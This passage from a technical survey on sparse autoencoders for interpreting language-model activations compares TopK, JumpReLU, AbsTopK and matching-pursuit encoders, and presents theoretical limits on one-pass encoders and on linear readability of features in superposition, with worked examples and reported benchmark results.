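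TopK needs no learned threshold, but it gives every activation the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the b × k largest entries from a batch of b activations, so k is only an average. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. Large public collections of SAEs have favoured JumpReLU, including Gemma Scope and the SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models presented in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For the smallest of these Qwen3 models, the dictionaries have about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms, with target k values of 80 and 160.

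### SAE encoders as a single step

The link between SAE encoders and iterative thresholding is exact in one case. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first iteration of non-negative ISTA gives

z = max(0, Dᵀx − λ)

This is a ReLU encoder with W = Dᵀ and every bias equal to −λ. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil, 2013) proved the result for a simple encoding that had done surprisingly well in image classification. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) extended it to newer SAEs, showing that one step with an L0 penalty gives JumpReLU and one step with a limit of k entries gives TopK. An SAE learns its encoder weights and biases instead of using Dᵀ and −λ, which can recover some of the accuracy lost by stopping after one step. Other encoders learn several steps.

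The word "recklessly" fits the approximation because, in the three-vector example, a single step of size 1 gives (2.4, 0, 0) and misses the second feature, which appears only at the second iteration.

Denil's experiments also showed that a code can be useful for telling images apart even when it is a poor solution to the sparse coding problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, codes from a single step gave the best classification accuracy and the worst reconstruction. The test did favour the single step, because Denil had chosen the penalty to maximise the single step's accuracy.

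### Signed codes and AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues object to ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK because they produce non-negative codes, which need two atoms for a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In one of their SAEs, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

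AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons with TopK and JumpReLU, tied in one and lost seven. The comparisons covered six tests at eight layers, two from each of four language models. AbsTopK led at all eight layers on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35, against 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK.

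They also used latents to steer models towards safer responses to harmful requests. At the same layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3. Difference-in-means, which computes a single direction from labelled examples, reached 80.6. At the other three layers tested, AbsTopK scored slightly lower than difference-in-means on safety but preserved general knowledge at least as well.

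Some of this advantage may come from the number of directions available. An AbsTopK SAE with m atoms can use 2m directions, the atoms and their opposites, while a TopK SAE of the same width has m. Zhu and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same width for a given model. A fairer test of whether models store opposites on one axis would compare AbsTopK with a TopK SAE twice as wide.

Allowing negative coefficients can also produce the wrong code. In the three-vector example, iterative hard thresholding that keeps the two coefficients with the largest absolute values begins with (1.67, 0, −1.33) and converges to (2, 0, −1), the same wrong code that signed L1 minimisation returns. A later section discusses whether signed codes make separate training runs agree more closely.

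### How a wrong k corrupts the dictionary

A threshold that is too high damages the dictionary as well as the code, because an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together and the atoms adapt to compensate for whatever the threshold removes. Searching for a better code with the same dictionary would therefore not undo all of the damage.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations with known features. Their smallest experiment had five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each was active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once, and the first feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set k to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The atoms for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature,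 with the same sign as the correlations.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true k of 11.

- At k = 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- At k = 5, every atom was affected, and the ones for the most frequent features suffered most.
- At k = 18, some atoms mixed features, but many were still correct.

Low values of k were also harder to recover from. An SAE that began training at k = 20 and moved gradually to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that began at k = 2 never fully recovered.

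A case with two features shows why training favours the mixture. Suppose the features are at right angles and have strength 1 when active. The first is active alone 40% of the time, both are active 40% of the time, and neither is active the remaining 20%. If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary misses the second feature whenever both are active, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. Replacing the first atom with a 60:40 mixture of the two features, rescaled to length 1, reduces the error to 0.154.

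Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs. Tilting an atom towards another feature by a small amount ε lowers the error in proportion to ε when the atom is in use and the other feature is active but left out. In all other cases, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to ε². The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum if some activations have more than k active features.

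The proof and the experiments do not fully match. The proof covers SAEs without biases and predicts a positive mixture even when two features coincide only by chance. The trained SAEs mixed in a negative component when the correlation was negative and mixed nothing when there was no correlation. This is probably because a trained SAE's bias can supply the average contribution of an omitted feature, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

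These results undermine the common practice of preferring the SAE with the lower reconstruction error at a given k. In the 50-feature experiment at k = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88, so this comparison would have rejected the correct dictionary. Much of the evidence for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs shows only that they reconstruct better at a given k, not that their atoms are closer to the true features. Human raters found Gated and ReLU features about equally interpretable, and a later comparison of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK features gave the same result.

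Nobody knows the true k of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between atoms. Atoms overlap more when many of them absorb the same feature, and in the synthetic experiments the average overlap was lowest near the true k. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of k values. Average overlap rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Classifiers using only a few latents per task, tested on more than 100 tasks, were also most accurate when k was near 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B they put the correct k at about 200 to 250, while most of the open SAEs they surveyed had values below 100.

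The minimum of the overlap measure is sometimes so broad that it can rule out a very low k but cannot identify the best one. The measure also works best if the true features are nearly at right angles, and the golden retriever atoms that Choi and colleagues found in CLIP suggest that related features may overlap. The peak in classification accuracy is useful separate evidence, but it measures whether the atoms are useful, not whether they are correct. A whole SAE may not have a single correct k. At k = 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE appeared to fire too often and others too rarely, which is possible because they all share one threshold.

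If k is between 200 and 250, Gemma-2-2B would also be near the limit of what sparse inference can recover. With 32,768 atoms, the rule of thumb from the phase-transition experiments requires about 2,040 dimensions at k = 200 and 2,440 at k = 250, and the model has 2,304. Training with a smaller k would make the codes easier to recover, but it would also distort the dictionary used to recover them.

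## Matching pursuit: choosing features one at a time

Matching pursuit is greedier than iterative thresholding, which adjusts every coefficient at every step. It finds the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced the method to signal processing, though statisticians already had a version called projection pursuit regression.

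### The two algorithms

Matching pursuit works as follows.

1. Set the residual r to x and every coefficient to zero.
2. Compute the inner product of r with each atom, and choose the atom with the largest absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the chosen atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the same inner product, from r.
5. Return to step 2 until r is small enough or the step limit is reached.

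For non-negative codes, step 2 chooses the largest inner product instead of the largest absolute value.

Each subtraction leaves the residual orthogonal to the atom just chosen, but not necessarily to atoms chosen earlier, because subtracting one atom can bring back part of another that overlaps with it. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) fixes this by refitting all the chosen coefficients by least squares after every choice. The residual is then orthogonal to every atom chosen so far, so the algorithm never chooses the same atom twice.

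In the three-vector example, the inner products of x = (2.5, 0.866) with the atoms are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so both algorithms start with D₁. This leaves a residual of (0, 0.866), whose inner products with the atoms are 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so the non-negative rule chooses D₂.

| Step | Atom | Matching pursuit | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D₁ | (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | D₂ | (2.5, 0.75, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
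| 3 | D₁ | (2.875, 0.75, 0) | finished |
| 4 | D₂ | (2.875, 0.9375, 0) | |
| Limit | | (3, 1, 0) | |

After two steps, matching pursuit's residual still has an inner product of 0.375 with D₁, so the algorithm has to select D₁ again. Every further pair of steps divides the remaining errors by four, but they never reach zero. Without the non-negative rule, D₂ and D₃ would tie at the second step, so orthogonal matching pursuit could end at (2, 0, −1), the same wrong code as before.

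The orthogonal version needs fewer steps than matching pursuit, but each step takes more computation. On one test signal, Pati and colleagues found that it took three to eight times as much computation as matching pursuit to reach a given error. On a signal made from exactly three atoms, it finished in three steps, and matching pursuit took about 20 times as much computation.

### Tropp's exact recovery condition

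A greedy algorithm succeeds if every choice it makes belongs to the true support. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, found a condition that ensures this. Let D_S be the matrix of atoms in the true support S. For any atom a outside S, let c be the coefficients that best approximate a, by least squares, as a combination of the atoms in S. The exact recovery condition is

‖c‖₁ < 1 for every atom a outside S

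As long as the choices so far are correct, the residual is a combination of the true atoms. Its inner product with a is therefore a weighted sum of its inner products with the true atoms, where the weights are the entries of c. If the absolute values of these weights add up to less than 1, the sum is smaller than the largest inner product with a true atom, so the algorithm chooses a true atom again. Orthogonal matching pursuit then recovers the code in k steps. Under the same condition, plain matching pursuit also chooses only true atoms, and basis pursuit recovers the code.

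A small case shows what can go wrong when an atom lies between two true ones. Take three atoms in three dimensions:

A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

Suppose A and B are active with strength 1 and C is absent, so x = (1, 1, 0). The inner products with x are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so matching pursuit chooses C first. The condition fails because the best approximation of C using A and B is 0.6A + 0.6B, and these coefficients sum to 1.2.

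With k = 2, orthogonal matching pursuit returns C at 0.94 and one of the true features at 0.44. It misses the other, and 22% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained. A third step would correct this by lowering C's coefficient to zero. Non-negative matching pursuit cannot lower C's coefficient because it only adds to coefficients, so it stalls with A and B at 0.28 and C at 1.2. The three atoms are linearly independent, so only one code fits x exactly, and basis pursuit would find it.

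The failure also depends on the strengths of A and B. If they were 3 and 1, the first inner products would be 3, 1 and 2.4, and both greedy choices would be right. Tropp proved a partial converse. If k-sparse codes are unique but the condition fails for some support, at least one activation with that support makes orthogonal matching pursuit choose a wrong atom at the first step.

Nobody knows the true support in advance, but the condition holds for every k-sparse code if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The same coherence bound guarantees uniqueness, and for the Gemma-sized dictionary it allows k = 24 at best. The three-vector example belongs to a family of dictionaries for which Tropp showed that the bound cannot be improved. In the example, D₃ = −D₁ − D₂, so the absolute coefficients sum to 2. Non-negative matching pursuit still succeeds because both coefficients are negative. This gives D₃ a negative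 inner product with the residual whenever a true atom has a positive one.

### Subtraction and overlapping features

If W = Dᵀ, a one-pass encoder scores every atom against the whole activation, including the parts that other features explain, so it can miss a feature that is present. In the three-vector example, the second feature scores −0.5 because the strong first feature points away from it. After matching pursuit subtracts the first feature, the second feature scores 0.75.

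The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an image model has "fur" and "tail" atoms with an inner product of 0.5, about the overlap that Choi and colleagues measured between golden retriever atoms. An image with no visible tail activates "fur" with strength 3 and "grass", which is orthogonal to both, with strength 1. The scores are 3 for fur, 1.5 for tail and 1 for grass, so a TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps fur and tail. Matching pursuit picks fur and subtracts it, which lowers the tail score to 0 and leaves grass at 1, so it picks grass second.

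Even with learned weights, a one-pass encoder has to score features that often occur together without knowing which of them it has already counted.

### MP-SAE

Valérie Costa and colleagues built an SAE around matching pursuit in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. Its encoder runs several matching pursuit steps with the decoder's dictionary, and training treats each step as a layer of a network. Each step uses only inner products, but the residual depends on all earlier choices, so later coefficients are nonlinear functions of the activation. An MP-SAE could therefore read features that are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

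The design targets hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if atoms at different levels of the hierarchy have an inner product of zero, though atoms at the same level may overlap. The definition follows earlier work on language models, which found that parent and child concepts are represented at right angles.

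This property is less closely tied to the algorithm than the name suggests. Matching pursuit makes the residual orthogonal to the last atom chosen, but the next atom need not be orthogonal to that one. In the three-vector example, the algorithm chooses D₁ and then D₂, whose inner product is −0.5. Costa and colleagues rely partly on the observation that residuals in trained MP-SAEs are often nearly orthogonal to all the atoms chosen earlier.

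They tested the idea on 20 synthetic concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. A child could be active only if its parent was, and an average of 1.36 concepts were active at once. The comparison included a ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the activation from several nested portions of its latents and so tends to learn general features first.

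| Overlap within a level | MP-SAE | Other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | recovered the dictionary and codes | ReLU and BatchTopK mixed parents into their children's atoms; Matryoshka sometimes avoided this but distorted the overlap between siblings |
| 0.6 | kept the hierarchy and part of the overlap | ReLU and BatchTopK kept part of the overlap; Matryoshka lost it |
| 0.9 | kept the hierarchy but lost the overlap | all degraded |

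Mixing parents and children is a form of feature absorption, in which a specific latent encodes part of what a general latent would otherwise encode. MP-SAE clearly succeeded at low overlap, but the test had as many dimensions as concepts, so it involved no superposition.

Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. In all four, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at comparable values of k. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, as measured by the Babel function, but the atoms it selected together for one input overlapped less. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories.

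Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 5 on image and caption embeddings from four vision-language models, using about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. For each latent, they divided its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A score near 1 means the latent responds mainly to images, and a score near 0 means it responds mainly to text. Most latents in standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many MP-SAE latents fell in between. They suggest that the early steps of MP-SAE remove what is specific to images or text and leave the shared meaning for later steps. That is plausible, but a latent that only corrects leftover errors in both kinds of input would also have an intermediate score.

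Each step of MP-SAE reduces the squared error by the square of the coefficient it adds, so a researcher can raise k after training without making the reconstruction worse. TopK doesn't guarantee this. In the small language model, reconstruction by a TopK SAE trained with k = 100 improved up to 100 latents and then worsened sharply, while MP-SAE's error kept falling.

### Digits and pen strokes

The companion study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same methods to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. MP-SAE again reconstructed best at every k. It has about half the parameters of the other SAEs because it has no encoder weights. With k fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs levelled off.

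At k = 10 and 1,000 atoms, the ReLU SAE's most frequent atoms looked like whole digits, while those of the JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs looked like pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both kinds, and generally used digit-like atoms first and strokes later. In one example, its first two atoms were enough to show a zero with a stroke inside it.

The study interprets this order as a hint of hierarchy, but the order comes partly from the algorithm, because a greedy first step picks the atom that explains the most. The differences between the dictionaries are more relevant to whether SAEs find the true variables. All the SAEs used the same images, so whether digits or strokes appeared to be the basic features depended on the encoder.

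### Inference-time optimisation

Researchers had combined pursuit with SAEs before MP-SAE. In 2024, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a pursuit algorithm, an approach called inference-time optimisation. It can improve the codes but leaves the dictionary unchanged.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a method that also builds its dictionary without gradient descent. It starts with the most frequent activations as atoms, then adds the training activations that the current dictionary reconstructs worst. Matching pursuit then finds the codes. With a million tokens, ITDA matched the performance of SAEs trained on hundreds of millions, and for GPT-2 it took minutes instead of hours.

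This saving is useful, but it also suggests that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary's atoms are individual features. If activations are sums of several features, an atom copied from an activation is normally a mixture of them. A dictionary of such mixtures can still reconstruct activations about as well as a trained SAE when matching pursuit chooses the codes.

### Better reconstruction without better features

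The first detailed test of MP-SAEs on a larger language model gave discouraging results. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, David Chanin trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 latents and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at k ≈ 85 and k ≈ 265. The MP-SAEs reconstructed best in every comparison, but they did worse on sparse probing with both one latent and 16. Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. The MP-SAEs also showed more feature absorption, which they had avoided in the 20-concept test. Training took about 24 hours, against about two for an ordinary SAE, because each matching pursuit step takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's entire one-pass encoding.

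Chanin described the comparison as not rigorous. His implementation also did not keep the atoms at length 1, and they became shorter in the runs with lower k. Subtracting with an atom of length 0.9 removes only 81% of the residual's component along that atom, so these SAEs were no longer running exact matching pursuit.

The probing result rests on one of the better measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later checked six common tests and found this kind of sparse probing the most reliable. On a fixed SAE, its accuracy varied by only about 0.2% between random seeds. AbsTopK's lead on spurious correlation removal counts for less, because scores on that test sometimes fell as an SAE trained. Chanin recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs.

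Checking whether MP-SAEs find the true features requires synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Most features belong to hierarchies, their frequencies vary widely, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than there were features, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on language models.

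The dictionary score is the average absolute inner product between atoms and the true directions paired with them. The code score is F1, which is high when a latent is active on the right activations and few others. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the highest F1, about 0.88.

The most informative experiment increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. At k = 25, this made reconstruction worse for every other type of SAE but better for MP-SAEs, even though the MP-SAEs' dictionary and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs fit the interference between features instead of the features.

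A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Among 4,096 random atoms in 1,536 dimensions, the best match to an arbitrary residual removes about 0.9% of its squared length. With the same number of atoms in 256 dimensions, it removes about 5%. A greedy encoder can therefore shrink the residual much faster in 256 dimensions, even when the residual contains nothing that its atoms represent. A one-pass encoder cannot use these matches in the same way because it never computes a residual.

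These results do not contradict Tropp's theorem, which assumes the correct dictionary and little overlap between its atoms. In the 768-dimensional data, a typical feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour by about 0.15, so the coherence bound guarantees recovery only up to k = 3 at most. The SAEs also had too few atoms to represent every feature, so there was no correct atom for part of the residual.

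SynthSAEBench may also understate the value of subtraction. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of those features are linearly accessible and can be detected in one step. The benchmark's feature directions are nearly orthogonal apart from crowding, and it has no groups like the golden retriever atoms, where subtracting one feature should help most in finding another. The 20-concept test had such groups but no superposition. Costa and colleagues presented MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear features, not as a better SAE for general use.

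## What a one-pass encoder can and cannot read

Matching pursuit subtracts each feature's contribution before selecting the next. A standard SAE encoder skips this subtraction, which makes it fast but means it cannot in general recover exact codes, even with the correct dictionary and the best possible weights.

### Why no ReLU encoder is exact

In the three-vector example, the atoms' inner products with x are 2.5, −0.5 and −2. A ReLU encoder that reuses the dictionary, with W = Dᵀ and no bias, therefore outputs (2.5, 0, 0) instead of (3, 1, 0).

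Training could choose better weights, but no weights give the right answer for every activation. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two coordinates of x. Solving x = Dz gives the strength of the first feature:

- x₁ + x₂/√3 if the second feature is also active
- x₁ − x₂/√3 if the third feature is also active

The formula x₁ + |x₂|/√3 covers both cases, but its slope in x₂ changes sign at x₂ = 0. A ReLU unit computes a single linear function wherever its output is positive, so it can match the formula on only one side of x₂ = 0.

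Three activations are enough to show the contradiction.

| Code | Activation | Correct output for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (2.5, 0.866) | 3 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (2.5, −0.866) | 3 |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |

The third activation lies halfway between the other two. A linear reading that equals 3 at both ends also equals 3 at the midpoint, where the correct value is 2.5. A bias does not help, because it shifts all three readings equally. The same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which return either the linear reading or zero.

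TopK has one advantage here, which is that with W = Dᵀ and k = 2, its two largest readings always belong to the right atoms when two features are active. However, the values are wrong. The correct coefficient is two-thirds of the difference between an atom's reading and the lowest of the three readings, which gives ⅔(2.5 + 2) = 3 and ⅔(−0.5 + 2) = 1. A one-pass encoder cannot apply this formula because that requires using one latent's reading to correct another's.

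### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that the failure is general. Suppose there are more features than dimensions, k is at least 2, and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so that a search could recover every k-sparse code. Then no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover them all.

The proof uses the matrix C = WD, whose entry in row i and column j is the reading of latent i when only feature j is active, with strength 1.

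1. If feature i is active alone, latent i must return its strength, so every diagonal entry of C is 1. The other latents must return zero, so every off-diagonal entry is zero or negative.
2. If features i and j are both active with strength 1, latent i reads 1 plus the entry in row i and column j. The correct value is 1, so that entry must be zero.
3. C is therefore the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But C is the product of an m-by-d matrix and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is less than m.

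The second step shows that a ReLU removes negative interference from the reading of an absent feature, because that reading is below zero, but cannot remove it from the reading of an active feature. This is why the theorem needs k to be at least 2. In the three-vector example, all overlaps are negative, and W = Dᵀ reads every code with a single active feature exactly.

The proof leaves out biases, though O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a related limit for on-or-off features in activations with random noise. With noise, an encoder can at best give the probability that a feature is on. If the feature's atom is neither parallel nor at right angles to some other atom, no function of a single inner product gives the correct probability for every activation.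 The result therefore covers ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs with shared weights, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether TopK keeps a latent depends on all the other readings.

Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain, so it makes the sprinkler less likely, even though it is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. The wet roof should lower the estimate for the sprinkler by an amount that depends on how wet the lawn is, and a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot reproduce that dependence.

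### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every k-sparse code, including codes that never occur in practice. Its second step uses every pair of features, but if two features are never active together, their entries in C only have to be zero or negative. The theorem also gives no estimate of the size of the error, so an encoder that satisfies it could be slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong on a few rare codes.

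It is therefore compatible with earlier results that look more favourable to autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues discuss several that guarantee success on most codes, assuming that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary or that the codes are drawn at random. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) proved one such result in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, for features that are independent, non-negative and bounded. If the atoms have length 1 and very little overlap, a one-pass ReLU encoder with W = Dᵀ and a suitable bias recovers the code approximately, with high probability. The recovery improves as the codes become sparser. The bias mainly corrects for the average activation by subtracting the interference expected on an average input. This works less well for features that tend to occur together, like the golden retriever atoms in CLIP, because the interference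 on a picture of a golden retriever is far from average.

A trained encoder can also perform worse than the best encoder of its kind. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem is about expressiveness, while experiments on trained encoders measure the effects of expressiveness and training together.

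### Measuring the gap on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues tested the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They compared an SAE with methods that search for each code and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with at least one extra layer between the activation and the code. They matched each latent to a feature and scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered values, where 1 is perfect.

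| Known at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes, used as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| True dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE; a search that began from the SAE's code scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than all the others on codes; sparse coding and MLPs scored about 10% higher than the SAE on the dictionary |

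The first comparison is the cleanest, because both encoders had the right answers to learn from and differed only in what they could compute. O'Neill and colleagues repeated it with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, and the gap was slightly larger. The larger test is also fairer, because its 200 dimensions exceed the roughly 156 needed for reliable recovery by the rule of thumb from the phase-transition experiments. The smaller test has only 8 dimensions and would need about 10. Across a range of other settings, sparse coding most clearly outperformed the SAE where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible.

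The search methods may have done better for a second reason. O'Neill and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. Unlike a search with an L1 penalty, a ReLU encoder cannot return negative coefficients.

They then trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens. The third was a locally competitive algorithm, an iterative form of sparse coding in which active latents suppress others with overlapping atoms. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe 500 latents per method. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each description to predict which texts would activate the latent.

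| | SAE | MLP encoder | Locally competitive algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average number of active latents | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Latents that never activate | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 of the predictions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reconstructed better than the SAE with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence that an encoder doesn't have to be simple for its features to make sense. They also argue that there is little reason to limit the encoder to one layer, since a transformer builds its activations over many layers.

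The result is weaker evidence that a smaller amortisation gap gives truer features. The locally competitive algorithm comes closest of the three to solving the sparse coding problem, yet its features were no easier to describe than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to not having tuned their implementation for the task. The description test also used each latent's ten strongest activations and did not examine whether GPT-2 uses the feature. An MLP with 8,448 hidden units could compute an easily described concept that GPT-2 never computes. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder with this danger in mind. The comparison also used a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and a JumpReLU or TopK SAE might have narrowed the difference.

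### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Small errors might not matter to an interpreter, and Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions it takes to keep them small. They require each feature to have one reading direction, not necessarily its atom, whose inner product with the activation is within ε of the feature's true coefficient. The same directions must work for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. In the terms of the first section, they ask when linear representation also gives linear accessibility.

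| Method of reading | Dimensions, up to a constant factor | With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear search such as basis pursuit | k log(m/k) is enough | about 920 |
| One inner product per feature | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 20,000 |

The upper bound for linear reading follows from how much the atoms overlap. If no two atoms overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can change any reading by at most ε. Random directions overlap this little once d is of the order of k² log m. The number of features, m, can therefore still grow exponentially with d, as the superposition hypothesis requires, but k can grow only about as fast as the square root of d.

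The lower bound is harder to prove, because the reading directions can be chosen to avoid the other atoms. Garg and colleagues again use the fact that the matrix C has rank at most d.

1. A matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry somewhere. This is a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon.
2. The same is true of the smaller matrix for any sufficiently large subset of the features, so every such subset contains two features that interfere.
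3. A theorem about graphs then shows that some feature must suffer interference of more than ε/k from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. When they are active together, the error exceeds ε.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not change how the requirement scales, even for the easier task of deciding whether a feature is on or off. The limit therefore applies to standard SAE encoders as well as purely linear probes.

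The two figures for a million features show only the scale of the difference. With an error of 0.5 and k = 100, the lower bound as stated applies only above 20 million features. The constants can also be large. At the same error, the random directions in the upper bound's proof would need more than 2 million dimensions for a million features, while giving each feature its own dimension would take only a million.

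### Typical inputs

The requirement of nearly k² dimensions covers the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers typical inputs instead. The atoms are random directions, the set of active features is fixed in advance, and the reading may fail with a small probability p. Interference then mostly cancels, and the required number of dimensions grows as k log m instead of roughly as k². Without noise, it is enough to have

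d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p)

The requirement now grows more slowly, but it is still high. For a million features, k = 100, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. A tighter calculation reduces this only a little. In Vompa's simulations, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare, and using that approximation lowers the requirement only to about 13,000. For a Gemma-sized dictionary of 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the formula guarantees a reading only up to k = 17.

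Suppose a million features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, fewer than a one-pass encoder requires, and 100 of the features are active with strength 1. By a rough calculation, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, almost every active feature passes, but so do about 8,000 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the inactive ones to about 8 but also excludes nearly a third of the active features. A search could in principle avoid this tradeoff, since by the rule of thumb it needs only about 1,840 dimensions.

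Vompa's guarantee also depends on feature directions being unrelated to which features occur together. A network could do better than random directions by giving features that often occur together directions that do not interfere. It could also do worse, and related features in trained dictionaries do overlap. Vompa notes that nobody knows how much, if at all, language models rely on linear accessibility.

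### Reading and writing directions

Garg and colleagues let each feature have two directions, as trained SAEs do. The decoder's atom is the direction in which the feature changes the activation, and the encoder's row of weights is the direction used to measure the feature. A feature can properly have both, although researchers have disagreed about which is its true direction.

With atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the plane, reading the first feature with its own atom gives z₁ + 0.8z₂, which is badly wrong whenever the second feature is active. The probe (1, −4/3) is exact because its inner product is 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second, even though its cosine with the first atom is only 0.6. To read a feature accurately, a probe should be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' atoms, but it doesn't have to point along that feature's own atom.

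Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which all the atoms point in nearly one direction and all the probes in nearly another, so that every probe is nearly orthogonal to its own atom. They start from nearly orthogonal directions, then add one long vector to every atom and a different long vector to every probe. The two long vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the starting directions, so they barely affect the readings.

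Such arrangements need long vectors. When an atom has length 1 and its probe is exact, their cosine is 1 divided by the probe's length. The probe (1, −4/3) has length 5/3, so its cosine with its atom is 3/5, and it amplifies any noise in the activation by 5/3. Garg and colleagues prove that if all atoms and probes have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each probe must nearly coincide with its atom. In a noisy network, the best linear probe will usually lie between the atom and the exact probe.

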